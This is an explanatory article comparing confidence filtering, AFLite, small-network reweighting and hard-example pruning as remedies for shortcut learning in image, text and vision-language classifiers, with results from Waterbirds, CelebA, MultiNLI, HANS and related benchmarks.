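# Does removing training samples fix shortcut learning? Confidence filtering and influence-function pruning compared

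## What is a shortcut, and why might deleting training examples remove it?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a model gets its answers right for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. A classifier trained on labeled examples can pick up any pattern that predicts the labels. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task and may fail in other data. The core feature is the evidence that defines the label. In a photograph of a duck on a pond, the duck is the core feature and the pond is a likely shortcut.

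Later work often takes its definition of a shortcut from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed, so it had learned position rather than shape. Tests on pictures with the original layout could not have revealed this, because position and shape give the same answers there. Similarly, a pneumonia detector identified the hospital from marks on the X-ray, such as a metal token, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

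*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes several research communities that study shortcut learning under different names and mostly cite their own members. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the language models of that time, found numerous studies in which larger models did no better, and some in which they used shortcuts more.

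One proposed remedy is to delete some training examples and retrain. The reasoning is easiest to follow on a data set whose makers planted the shortcut on purpose.

### Waterbirds and the other test beds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a data set, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Label and background together make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

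A waterbird on water is a bias-aligned example, and a waterbird on land is bias-conflicting. The terms come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which defines an example as bias-aligned when a rule that uses only the shortcut classifies it correctly.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, fits a model so as to minimise its average loss over all training examples, with no correction for shortcuts. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the result. Suppose a share λ of the examples conflict with the cue. A predictor that reads nothing but the cue then has an average accuracy of 1 − λ and is wrong on every bias-conflicting example, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) sets out. On data like Waterbirds that would be 95% on average and zero in two of the four groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy,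 the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues measured both figures for ordinary training on Waterbirds and on two other collections:

| Data set | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
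| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

All three models fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples even in their worst group. The bird model classified all 56 bias-conflicting waterbirds correctly in training but still misclassified two in five test images in its worst group, so fitting the bias-conflicting examples does not show that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

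CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It contains 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English and is used for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is an older collection for the same task, with 570,000 pairs whose premises are image captions, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024).

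Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in both SNLI and MultiNLI, and their word choices were correlated with the labels. For example, they often wrote contradictions by adding "no" or "never". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It found the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

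*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which is only a test set, to catch models that answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", though both sentences use the same words. MultiNLI contains 2,158 training pairs that support this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on HANS examples where the rule works, but mostly scored under 10% where it fails, compared with 50% for random guessing.

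### Why a model relies on the cue

The simplest account uses a logistic model, which adds up weighted cues and turns the sum into a probability. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 equally often, each cue is also +1 or −1, and the shortcut agrees with the label with probability r. When the shortcut is +1, the odds that the label is +1 are r to 1 − r. If the cues are independent given the label, their odds multiply, so their log-odds add. The best-fitting model therefore gives the shortcut a weight proportional to log(r/(1 − r)). Alavi (2026) proves this in *Peel, Don't Whack* for a model with one core feature and any number of shortcuts.

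At 95% agreement, the weight is ln 19, or about 2.9. It falls to 2.2 at 90%, 1.4 at 80% and zero at 50%, where the cue carries no information about the label.

The core feature gets its weight by the same formula, and on a bias-conflicting example the two features favor different labels. A core feature that agrees with the label 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6 and outweighs a 95% shortcut. If it agrees only 90% of the time, the shortcut outweighs it, and the model gets bias-conflicting examples wrong even when the core feature indicates the right label. This isn't a fitting error, because following the more reliable cue is the best policy on the training distribution.

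Deleting examples can reduce the shortcut's weight because that weight is the logarithm of r/(1 − r), the number of bias-aligned examples divided by the number of bias-conflicting ones. Take 100 examples, 95 aligned and 5 conflicting. Deleting aligned examples until only five remain brings r to 50% and the weight to zero, but it discards 90 of the 100 examples. Deleting half of the aligned examples lowers the weight by only 0.7, from 2.9 to about 2.3, and the next halving lowers it by another 0.7. A method that finds and deletes most of the aligned examples can therefore leave much of the incentive to use the shortcut in place. Deleting conflicting examples by mistake increases the weight, and losing four of the five raises it to 4.6.

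Deleting too many examples can also reverse the shortcut or create a new one. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) derives the best linear weights separately for each kind of example in a simple model with bell-curve features. The weight on the cue is positive for aligned examples and equally large but negative for conflicting ones, so a model trained only on conflicting examples would learn the shortcut in reverse. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this problem for text in 2018. Removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a new cue for those labels.

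The log-odds account attributes errors to a core feature that is less reliable than the shortcut, so it does not explain errors in Waterbirds, where the bird always determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this problem in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, a task that the digit images alone were enough to solve, and added a two-valued feature to imitate a background colour. At test time they reversed the colour completely. Test accuracy fell steadily as they raised the colour's agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%. They traced the failure to two kinds of skew that the correlation introduces into the data, and showed that linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut in such tasks when both are absent.

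Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) gave a geometric reason in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* A classifier that separates its training data perfectly tends towards the boundary midway between the outermost points of the two classes. A large group has more far-out points than a small one because it has more points overall, and this tilts the boundary. Deleting examples until the groups are equal in size restores the symmetry. The argument holds only for data with tails. When values are spread evenly up to a hard edge, a small group extends about as far as a large one, so deletion makes no difference.

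Nam and colleagues concluded that even when a cue usually agrees with the label, it hurts only if it is easier to learn than the task. They used images of coloured digits in which colour and digit agreed in 99% of the training examples. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50% on balanced test data, against 96% for one trained without the bias. When the task was to recognise the colour instead, the digit did almost no harm (99.97% against 100%).

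Balancing the groups works well when they are known. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, balanced them by deleting or reweighting examples and matched the best methods of the time, which were slower and had more settings to tune.

### Choosing what to delete without group labels

In practice, nobody has labelled which photographs have a misleading background, and often nobody knows that the background is the problem. Delzer and Bender found that manual labelling is often infeasible, and that an automated tool for finding the groups worked poorly on complex features and very small minorities. The training data can also be insufficient in principle, because, as Alavi notes from earlier work, two different causal models can produce identical data but differ in which feature is stable. Any score that replaces the missing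 labels must therefore rely on an assumption or extra information.

Confidence filtering assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. It ranks training examples by how easily or confidently a model predicts their labels. The reasoning comes from Nam and colleagues, who found that during training the loss on bias-aligned examples fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and fell only later. An example that a model fits early is therefore probably aligned, and deleting such examples should lower r. Recent work on text offers some support. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the words in an SNLI hypothesis predicted, with more than 78% accuracy, whether a hypothesis-only model would be highly confident about it. For contradictions, the predictive words were "not",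 "nobody", "no" and "never". But that model could rely only on shortcuts. With the full input, an example can also be easy because its core feature is plain, or hard because its label is wrong.

Influence pruning deletes the training examples with the highest estimated harm, then retrains the model. The estimates come from an influence function, a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The experimenter picks a set of test examples, and a training example is harmful if the formula predicts that removing it would lower the loss on that set. If the set consists of waterbirds on land, the landbirds on land should rate as harmful because they tie a land background to the label "landbird". Choosing the test examples gives the method extra information, but it requires already having a few cases where the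 shortcut fails. If 95% of the test images are aligned, using the background lowers the loss, and the ratings could identify the wrong examples.

### What a fair deletion experiment needs

Testing either ranking requires deleting the examples and training a new model. The new model has to start from the same initial weights as the one it is compared with, since a model that continues from the old trained weights has already learned from the deleted examples. The amount of training matters too, because one pass over a smaller set contains fewer update steps. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used proportionally more passes for smaller sets, so that every model got the same number of steps. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training on the full Waterbirds set gave a worst-group accuracy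 of 60.0% after 300 passes and 6.7% after one. Alavi's baseline for the same data set is 74.1%. A ten-point gain over another paper's baseline may therefore have nothing to do with deletion.

A second model should be trained with the same number of examples removed at random. This random-removal baseline separates the effect of which examples are removed from the effect of having less data. The effect of having less data is considerable. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that as random subsets of Waterbirds got smaller, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy dropped substantially. They also kept the classes balanced, because removing examples by score can eliminate most of one class and change the result for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

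The comparison also needs several random seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI test pairs. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A single pruned model could therefore seem to have lost the shortcut only because of a lucky seed. A sound design gives the pruned model and its random-removal control the same seed, and repeats the pair over several seeds.

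Finally, the test set has to contain cases where the shortcut fails. Within each class, the Waterbirds test images are split equally between land and water backgrounds. HANS scores are harder to interpret because the shortcut rules give the right answer on half of its pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Alavi's 59.0% for ordinary training is therefore not far above the score a model would get by using only the shortcut.

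The same goes for the validation data on which researchers choose their settings, including how many examples to delete. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter much more at this stage than during training. Waterbirds comes with a balanced validation set, which Sagawa and colleagues themselves called untypical. Delzer and Bender found that the choice of settings became unreliable when the validation set had only a handful of minority examples. A deletion method that ranks examples without group labels still uses those labels if it tunes the number of deletions on worst-group accuracy.

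## What happens when the examples a model finds easiest are removed?

Confidence filtering deletes examples that a weak model gets right, on the assumption that the model relied on a shallow cue. This assumption is safest when the weak model could not have used the core feature at all, as with a classifier that is given only the hypothesis of an inference pair. It becomes less reliable as the model gets stronger.

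### Scoring how easy an example is

Held-out predictability is the share of correct predictions an example receives from classifiers that did not train on it. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means the example is easy.

The EL2N score measures a model's error on an example early in training. Let y be the true label, written as a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and let p be the list of the model's predicted probabilities. The score is ‖p − y‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Researchers usually average it over several networks. With three classes, a prediction of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for an example of the first class scores 0.12, while a prediction of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 scores 1.07. Harder examples have higher scores, so removing the easiest examples means removing those with the lowest EL2N.

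A third option is to train a deliberately small network on the whole training set and record the probability it gives to each example's correct label.

Unlike held-out predictability, EL2N and small-network confidence come from models trained on the examples being scored. A large network eventually fits even the bias-conflicting examples, so its confidence at the end of training is a poor guide to which examples were easy. Computing EL2N early in training, or using a network too small to memorise much, can avoid this problem.

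### How AFLite works

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, uses held-out predictability. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave it a theoretical footing and tested what happens to models trained on the filtered data. The procedure, with the settings they used to build a harder version of the caption-based SNLI collection, is as follows:

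1. Fine-tune a language model on a random tenth of the data and never use that tenth again. With this model, turn every other example into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents it.
2. Pick 50,000 examples at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings, and predict the labels of all the rest. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
3. For each example, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of predictions it received. This is its predictability score.
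4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than 10,000 reach the threshold, or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

The embeddings never change, so each round requires only cheap linear classifiers and no retraining of the language model.

Suppose a dataset of 500,000 examples includes the invented pair "Two boys are kicking a ball" and "Nobody is playing", labelled a contradiction. Each split leaves out nine in ten examples, so the pair receives about 58 predictions. If 55 are correct, its score is 55/58, or 0.95. If 10,000 other examples score higher, the pair is not removed in that round. Twenty rounds later, 300,000 examples remain, and most of the other "nobody" contradictions have been removed. The pair now receives about 53 predictions, of which 37 are correct. Its score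 has dropped to 0.70, which is below the threshold for removal, so it stays in the dataset.

Le Bras and colleagues also tried deleting the most predictable examples in a single pass with a single model, without this rescoring. The resulting set was easier for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which reached 72.1% accuracy on it, against 62.6% on an AFLite set of the same size.

The average predictability score over a data set is the expected accuracy of such a linear classifier on held-out examples. AFLite therefore searches for a large subset on which that accuracy is as low as possible. The search is greedy because an exact one would have to compare exponentially many subsets. The objective does not distinguish shortcuts from core features, so if the embedding makes the core feature easy to read, AFLite will also delete examples that are predictable from that feature.

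Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data with a planted shortcut. The two classes formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and extra features revealed the label for 75% of the points. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering cut a linear model's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. The accuracy of a model with curved decision boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had removed much of the shortcut and left the task solvable. But this case was favourable, because a linear classifier could use the shortcut but not the circles.

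### Retraining on the filtered data

For the main experiment, Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI from 550,000 training pairs to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa-large on the full set, on the filtered set and on 182,000 randomly chosen pairs, with five seeds each, and tested the models on other datasets without further training.

One of these was HANS, restricted to the pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. These pairs are of three kinds. Lexical-overlap pairs rearrange words from the premise, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer. In subsequence pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. For example, "The judge near the actor smiled" does not entail "The actor smiled". In constituent pairs, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit from the premise. For example, "If the guest left, the host slept" does not entail "The guest left". The table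 gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Test | Full data (550,000) | Random subset (182,000) | AFLite subset (182,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 (2.2) | 56.6 (14.7) | 94.1 (3.5) |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 (3.4) | 19.6 (5.6) | 46.3 (6.0) |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 (7.1) | 13.8 (2.9) | 38.5 (15.2) |
| World knowledge and common sense | 51.8 (1.6) | 56.4 (0.8) | 53.9 (1.6) |
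| Stress test, competence | 77.9 (2.5) | 68.4 (3.0) | 79.1 (1.0) |
| Stress test, noise such as typos | 79.8 (0.8) | 78.6 (0.4) | 79.5 (0.4) |

The comparison with a random subset makes the HANS result convincing. Removing two-thirds of the data at random made the model much worse on all three kinds of pair. AFLite removed just as many examples, but the model trained on the rest beat the one trained on the full data by 5.7, 18.1 and 16.8 points. It beat the model trained on the random subset by 25 to 38 points, so the choice of examples clearly mattered. The pairs that AFLite removed had more word overlap than those it kept, which is a plausible explanation for the improvement.

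However, filtering did not eliminate the shortcut. The filtered model still scored below chance (50%) on subsequence and constituent pairs. The gain on constituent pairs is also uncertain, because a standard deviation of 15.2 points over five seeds gives the mean a standard error of about 7 points.

Part of the gain may instead come from the model becoming more reluctant to answer "entailment". These HANS scores cover only pairs whose right answer is "not entailed", so that reluctance would raise them even if the model understood nothing better. Filtering did change the mix of labels, leaving many more neutral pairs than contradictions. Scores on the other half of HANS, or a control with the same mix of labels, would help settle this.

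Results outside HANS were mixed. Accuracy on predicate-argument structure, which tests who did what to whom, fell from 72.6% to 69.9%. Scores for logic and word meaning rose by less than a point. On world knowledge, the random subset did best, so AFLite's gain over the full data there is not evidence that its choice of examples helped.

The advantage over training on the full data did not extend to images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the ImageNet photograph collection down to 40% and tested on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Their strongest network scored 20.6% after training on everything, 10.4% on the filtered set and 8.5% on a random 40%. Filtering was therefore about two points better than random selection, but about ten points worse than using all the data. They suggest that language tasks tolerate the loss of data because models such as RoBERTa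 have already gained so much knowledge from pretraining, while the image networks were trained from scratch. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) also found that filtering reduced accuracy on unfamiliar data in question answering and image classification.

### The fall from 92% to 62%

Le Bras and colleagues also report that accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% when they filtered more aggressively, down to 92,000 training pairs, and filtered the evaluation pairs as well. This fall shows that the surviving pairs are hard, but it does not measure robustness. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy examples along with the biased ones.

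Some of the examples left after filtering may be hard because their labels are doubtful. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to evaluation data only, using embeddings from 18 language models. When the filter used a stronger model, human annotators had agreed less on the labels of the remaining examples. The examples removed in the first round had consistently high agreement. Filtering also made the ranking of the tested models unstable, and a model usually dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model.

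Each round of AFLite probably raises the share of label errors in training data too. Few predictions match a wrong label, so a mislabeled example gets a low predictability score and AFLite keeps it. Deleting hard examples would reduce this problem.

### Confidence from a deliberately small network

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, assumed that a trivial solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. They trained a small network first and used its confidence to weight the examples for a large one. If the small network assigns probability p to the correct label, the example gets weight 1 − p. An image with p = 0.98 gets a weight of 0.02, and one with p = 0.60 gets 0.40, twenty times as much. No example is deleted outright, but those with p close to 1 have almost no effect on the large network's training.

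The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a separate model trained for each of the 45 pairs of classes. In each pair, 30% of the training images carried a planted shortcut, either a line of three coloured pixels in a corner (red for one class and blue for the other) or a faint noise pattern. The small network had a single convolutional layer with four channels. The large ones were ResNet-56 and VGG-11, two standard image networks.

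After ordinary training, the large networks did very well on test images with matching marks and poorly on images with the other class's mark. After training with the small network's weights, accuracy was similarly high on matching, swapped and unmarked images. The results are averages over ten runs for each pair.

Dagaev and colleagues then repeated the procedure with weights from a network as large as the final one. It helped less on swapped marks and lowered accuracy on unmarked images. When the shortcut was the coloured line, a simple classifier given only an image's weight could tell whether the image carried the shortcut 91.5% of the time with the small network's weights and 70.0% of the time with the large network's. Always answering "no mark" would also score 70%, because 70% of the images had no mark. The large network's confidence thus carried almost no usable information about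 the shortcut, which explains the weaker results.

Even a small network can be too capable for an easy task. The benefit shrank for class pairs that are simple to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, probably because the small network could learn something about the animals and vehicles themselves. Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees the right size. Their test was also easier than Waterbirds, because 70% of the training images had no shortcut and the model could learn the core feature from them at nearly full weight. In Waterbirds, only 5% of the images show a bird against a conflicting background.

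### Is an easy example a biased one?

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested the assumption behind all these methods. They compared a main model, BERT, with two kinds of weak model, a BERT that saw only part of the input and the much smaller TinyBERT. The tasks were MultiNLI and FEVER, in which a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. They called an example easy if both the main and the weak model got it right, which was true of 55% to 67% of examples.

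Amirkhani and Pilehvar removed one word at a time from each easy example and recorded how much the main and weak models' scores for the correct label changed. They used these changes to profile which words each model relied on, and measured how similar the two profiles were. They set the cut-off for "different" using 1,000 examples that two people had judged by hand. In about a third of the easy examples, the main model relied on clearly different words from the weak model. For TinyBERT on FEVER, the share was close to half. In one MultiNLI pair, the weak model based its answer mostly on "never", while the main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. They concluded that reducing the weight of every easy example wastes training data.

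They caution that a main model relying on different words may still be using a different shortcut. They did not retrain anything, so the study cannot show whether keeping these examples would produce a better model.

A bias-aligned example strengthens the correlation between cue and label regardless of which words a trained model uses to classify it. For example, AFLite deleted an SNLI pair with the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". The entailment is obvious from the meaning, but the pair also fits the word-overlap rule perfectly. Deleting it weakens the shortcut but also discards a good example of entailment. The objection therefore shows that filtering is wasteful, but not that it fails to reduce the correlation.

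Removing the examples a weak model finds easiest can also discard useful ones, and how many depends on the weak model. Dagaev and colleagues' results suggest that a sufficiently limited network mostly picks out shortcut examples, at least when the shortcut is simple and deliberately planted. Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that contradictions were the safest to discount, because the main model mostly used the same cues on them as the weak model did. On entailments, the main model more often used other evidence.

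### Dropping questions that a model can answer without the image

Recent work applies the same idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or videos. A model can answer "a rope" when asked what a climber relies on while descending a cliff, even if it hasn't watched the video. The weak model here is a blind model, which receives the text but no pictures or video, so its correct answers must come from the wording, general knowledge or luck.

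Lee and Hwang (2026) ran the best-controlled retraining experiment, in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*. They scored each training example by how much the image helps, measured as the model's loss on the correct answer with a blurred image minus its loss with the real one. A loss of 1.5 with the blurred image and 0.6 with the real one gives a score of 0.9. They kept the top 70% of the image examples and retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open vision-language model. In a second version, they also ignored individual answer words that the image did not help to predict.

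| Training data | Open-ended questions (higher is better) | MMBench, multiple choice (higher is better) | CHAIR, invented objects (lower is better) | MMHal, invented content (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 59.02 | 65.46 | 52.93 | 71.25 |
| Random 70% | 56.91 | 55.97 | 54.88 | 74.49 |
| Top 70% by score | 58.12 | 57.56 | 50.23 | 68.14 |
| Top 70%, selected words only | 61.19 | 66.33 | 49.10 | 61.82 |

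Choosing examples by score beat random removal on all four tests. Lee and Hwang write that it also beat training on the full data on all four, but their figures support this only for the two tests of invented content. On MMBench, deletion alone lowered the score by almost eight points, and the score recovered only when they also selected words. The model trained with both steps also did better with misleading captions, a direct test of reliance on text, but that improvement cannot be attributed to deletion alone.

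Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from a simpler filter in *Watch Before You Answer*. They gave GPT-5-mini 263,071 training questions without the images or videos and dropped the 31% that it answered correctly. They then trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest by reinforcement learning. With 64 frames per video, it averaged 59.5% on three video tests, against 53.3% for a model trained on all the questions. On the test questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer without the video, the model trained on the filtered questions scored 47.9% and the other scored 42.9%.

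That comparison has no random-removal baseline, and its full-data model is Video-R1, which another team had already trained. Video-R1 scored below the original Qwen model, which averaged 57.2% without extra training. Video-R1's training included a supervised warm-up, and a supervised variant of Qwen also scored below the original, at 55.1%, so part of the 6.2-point gap may come from the training recipe. The gain over the original model is 2.3 points. A filter that relies on one blind attempt also drops questions the model guessed correctly by luck, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

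Filtering out text shortcuts does not necessarily help with visual ones. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) gave three models two attempts at each of 2,118 training questions without the image, and dropped every question that any model got right both times. They trained on 641 of the remaining 691. On SpuriVerse, which tests misleading visual associations such as scaffolding that suggests construction work, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 47.4% to 44.5% after reinforcement learning on the filtered questions. Their main system, which separates visual perception from reasoning, improved after training on the same questions. They never trained on the unfiltered questions, so the effect of the filter alone is unknown. *UniVLR* (2026) describes a related filter that drops problems a model can already solve from the question and image without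 drawing intermediate steps. It attributes a failure of training on the unfiltered data to spurious correlations.

Other projects filter only the test. *EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 3,521 questions about skilled physical activities that excludes any question more than 20% of a group of blind language models got right. This makes the test harder to pass by guessing from the text, without changing any model.

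In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted AFLite's loop to remove test questions and compared it with random removal on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning from video. One model scored 57.1% with the video and 44.7% without it, a gap of 12.4 points. Deleting 54% of the questions with hand-written rules widened the gap to 16.7 points. The automated loop widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7, and random removal left it about the same. Because the model stayed the same, the wider gap reflects a better test.

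The same study shows why the training data matter as well. Training the model on 10,000 questions written with VSI-Bench's own templates raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so much of what it learned did not depend on the video. Brown and colleagues pruned the test questions but not the training questions.

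## When does removing the hardest examples work better?

Mulchandani and Kim (2025) argue in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that a network learns a shortcut mainly from a few examples whose core features are hard to learn. They therefore delete the hardest examples, whereas AFLite deletes the easiest.

### A line on 100 images

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on the ordinary images and computed each image's EL2N score after ten of the 160 passes. These images had no planted shortcut, so the score measured how hard the object itself was to recognise. They then drew a vertical line down the middle of 100 images from one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. They did this once with the 100 easiest images in the class and once with the 100 hardest. To measure reliance on the line, they drew it on every test image of a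 second class and counted how many the network classified as the first class.

The network made almost none of these errors when the line was on easy images, but it misclassified almost the whole second class when the line was on the hardest ones. A larger line did not change the result for easy images, whereas on hard images the network relied heavily on even the smallest line. In further runs with images of intermediate difficulty, errors rose more than proportionally with difficulty.

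The effect also appeared in text. Mulchandani and Kim removed every MultiNLI pair that contained a negation word, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 remaining contradictions. They tested the model on neutral and entailed pairs with the same word added. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% when no training pair contained "never", 55.2% when the word was added to the 100 easiest contradictions, and 1.0% when it was added to the 100 hardest. Adding it to the easiest contradictions still lowered accuracy by about 12 points, although they conclude that easy examples do not contribute to the shortcut.

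### Why hard examples teach the shortcut

In a logistic model, each training example pushes up the weight of a cue it contains in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the correct label. Suppose the shortcut is a line that appears in 100 easy images and 100 hard ones. If the core feature alone brings p to 0.99 on the easy images, their combined push towards using the line is 100 × 0.01, or 1. If it brings p to only 0.20 on the hard images, their combined push is 100 × 0.80, or 80. The hard images push more because the core feature leaves more loss for the line to reduce.

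The course of training fits this explanation. When the line was on easy images, the network relied on it during the first half of training and then stopped. Early on, the network had not yet learned the objects, so the line reduced the loss even on easy images. Later it could classify those images from the objects alone. When the line was on hard images, the network's reliance on it stayed the same or grew in the second half.

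The log-odds account from the first section cannot explain this difference, because the two versions differed only in the difficulty of the core feature. Both had the same number of bias-aligned examples. The line also predicted the label perfectly in both, since no training image outside the first class had it.

A network can also remove leftover loss by memorising individual examples. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learn a simple explanation for most of the data and memorise the exceptions. Memorisation can bring the training loss to zero, after which training no longer pushes the network to replace the shortcut. This may have happened when the model of Sagawa and colleagues perfectly fitted the 56 waterbirds on land.

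In the North Carolina State University press release *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI* (2025), Kim explains that the hardest examples can be "noisy and ambiguous" and are the most likely to force a network to rely on irrelevant information. Some may also be mislabelled. *Data Pruning* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, pruning by EL2N gave results similar to an ideal ranking that removes mislabelled examples first. Deleting the hardest examples can therefore improve a model partly by removing label errors, regardless of its effect on the shortcut.

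### Men with glasses

Mulchandani and Kim next tested deletion itself, on a gender classifier trained on CelebA faces. The training set had 5,000 women without glasses, 2,500 men without glasses and 2,500 men with them. Everyone with glasses in the training set was a man, and the worst group was women with glasses, whom the model saw only at test time.

Mulchandani and Kim substantially raised accuracy on women with glasses by removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses, with no significant drop in overall accuracy. They describe the removed images as 1% of the training set, but by their own image counts they removed 250 of 10,000, or 2.5%. Removing the easiest men with glasses did not help, even when they removed 97% of them. By the same counts, that left only 75 men with glasses, all hard examples, and these were enough to sustain the shortcut.

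The experiment did not include a baseline that removed examples at random. But deleting the same number of easy examples did not produce the same improvement, so having less data cannot explain it.

Choosing these images required knowing who wore glasses. Mulchandani and Kim then deleted the hardest images in each class without using that information, removing an equal share from both classes. Accuracy on women with glasses rose again. This worked because glasses had little effect on how hard an image was. Men with glasses were about equally common at every level of difficulty, so the hardest images included the hardest men with glasses.

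Mulchandani and Kim found a similar benefit on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes with strong background cues. Skis and dog sleds, for example, both tend to appear with snow, trees and people. Deleting the hardest images reduced the share of dog sleds that the model misclassified as skis. They did not tune any settings in these two tests, which avoids the problem of using group labels to choose how much to delete.

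### When the shortcut makes an example easy

Deleting the examples that are hardest overall works only if the shortcut has little effect on difficulty. Mulchandani and Kim call a shortcut strong when it is much easier to learn than the core feature. Its strength depends on how many examples contain it, how much of the image it covers and how consistent its appearance is. A weak shortcut can still predict the label perfectly, as glasses did in the CelebA test.

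A network quickly fits an example with a strong shortcut, even if the object is hard to recognise. When the line in the CIFAR-10 test was strong, nearly all the images with it fell in the easier half of the training set. When the line was weaker, they were spread evenly. Both lines caused errors, at a rate of 58.0% for the strong line and 13.8% for the weaker one. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the training pairs contained almost half of the pairs with the shortcut, and the hardest quarter contained only 15%.

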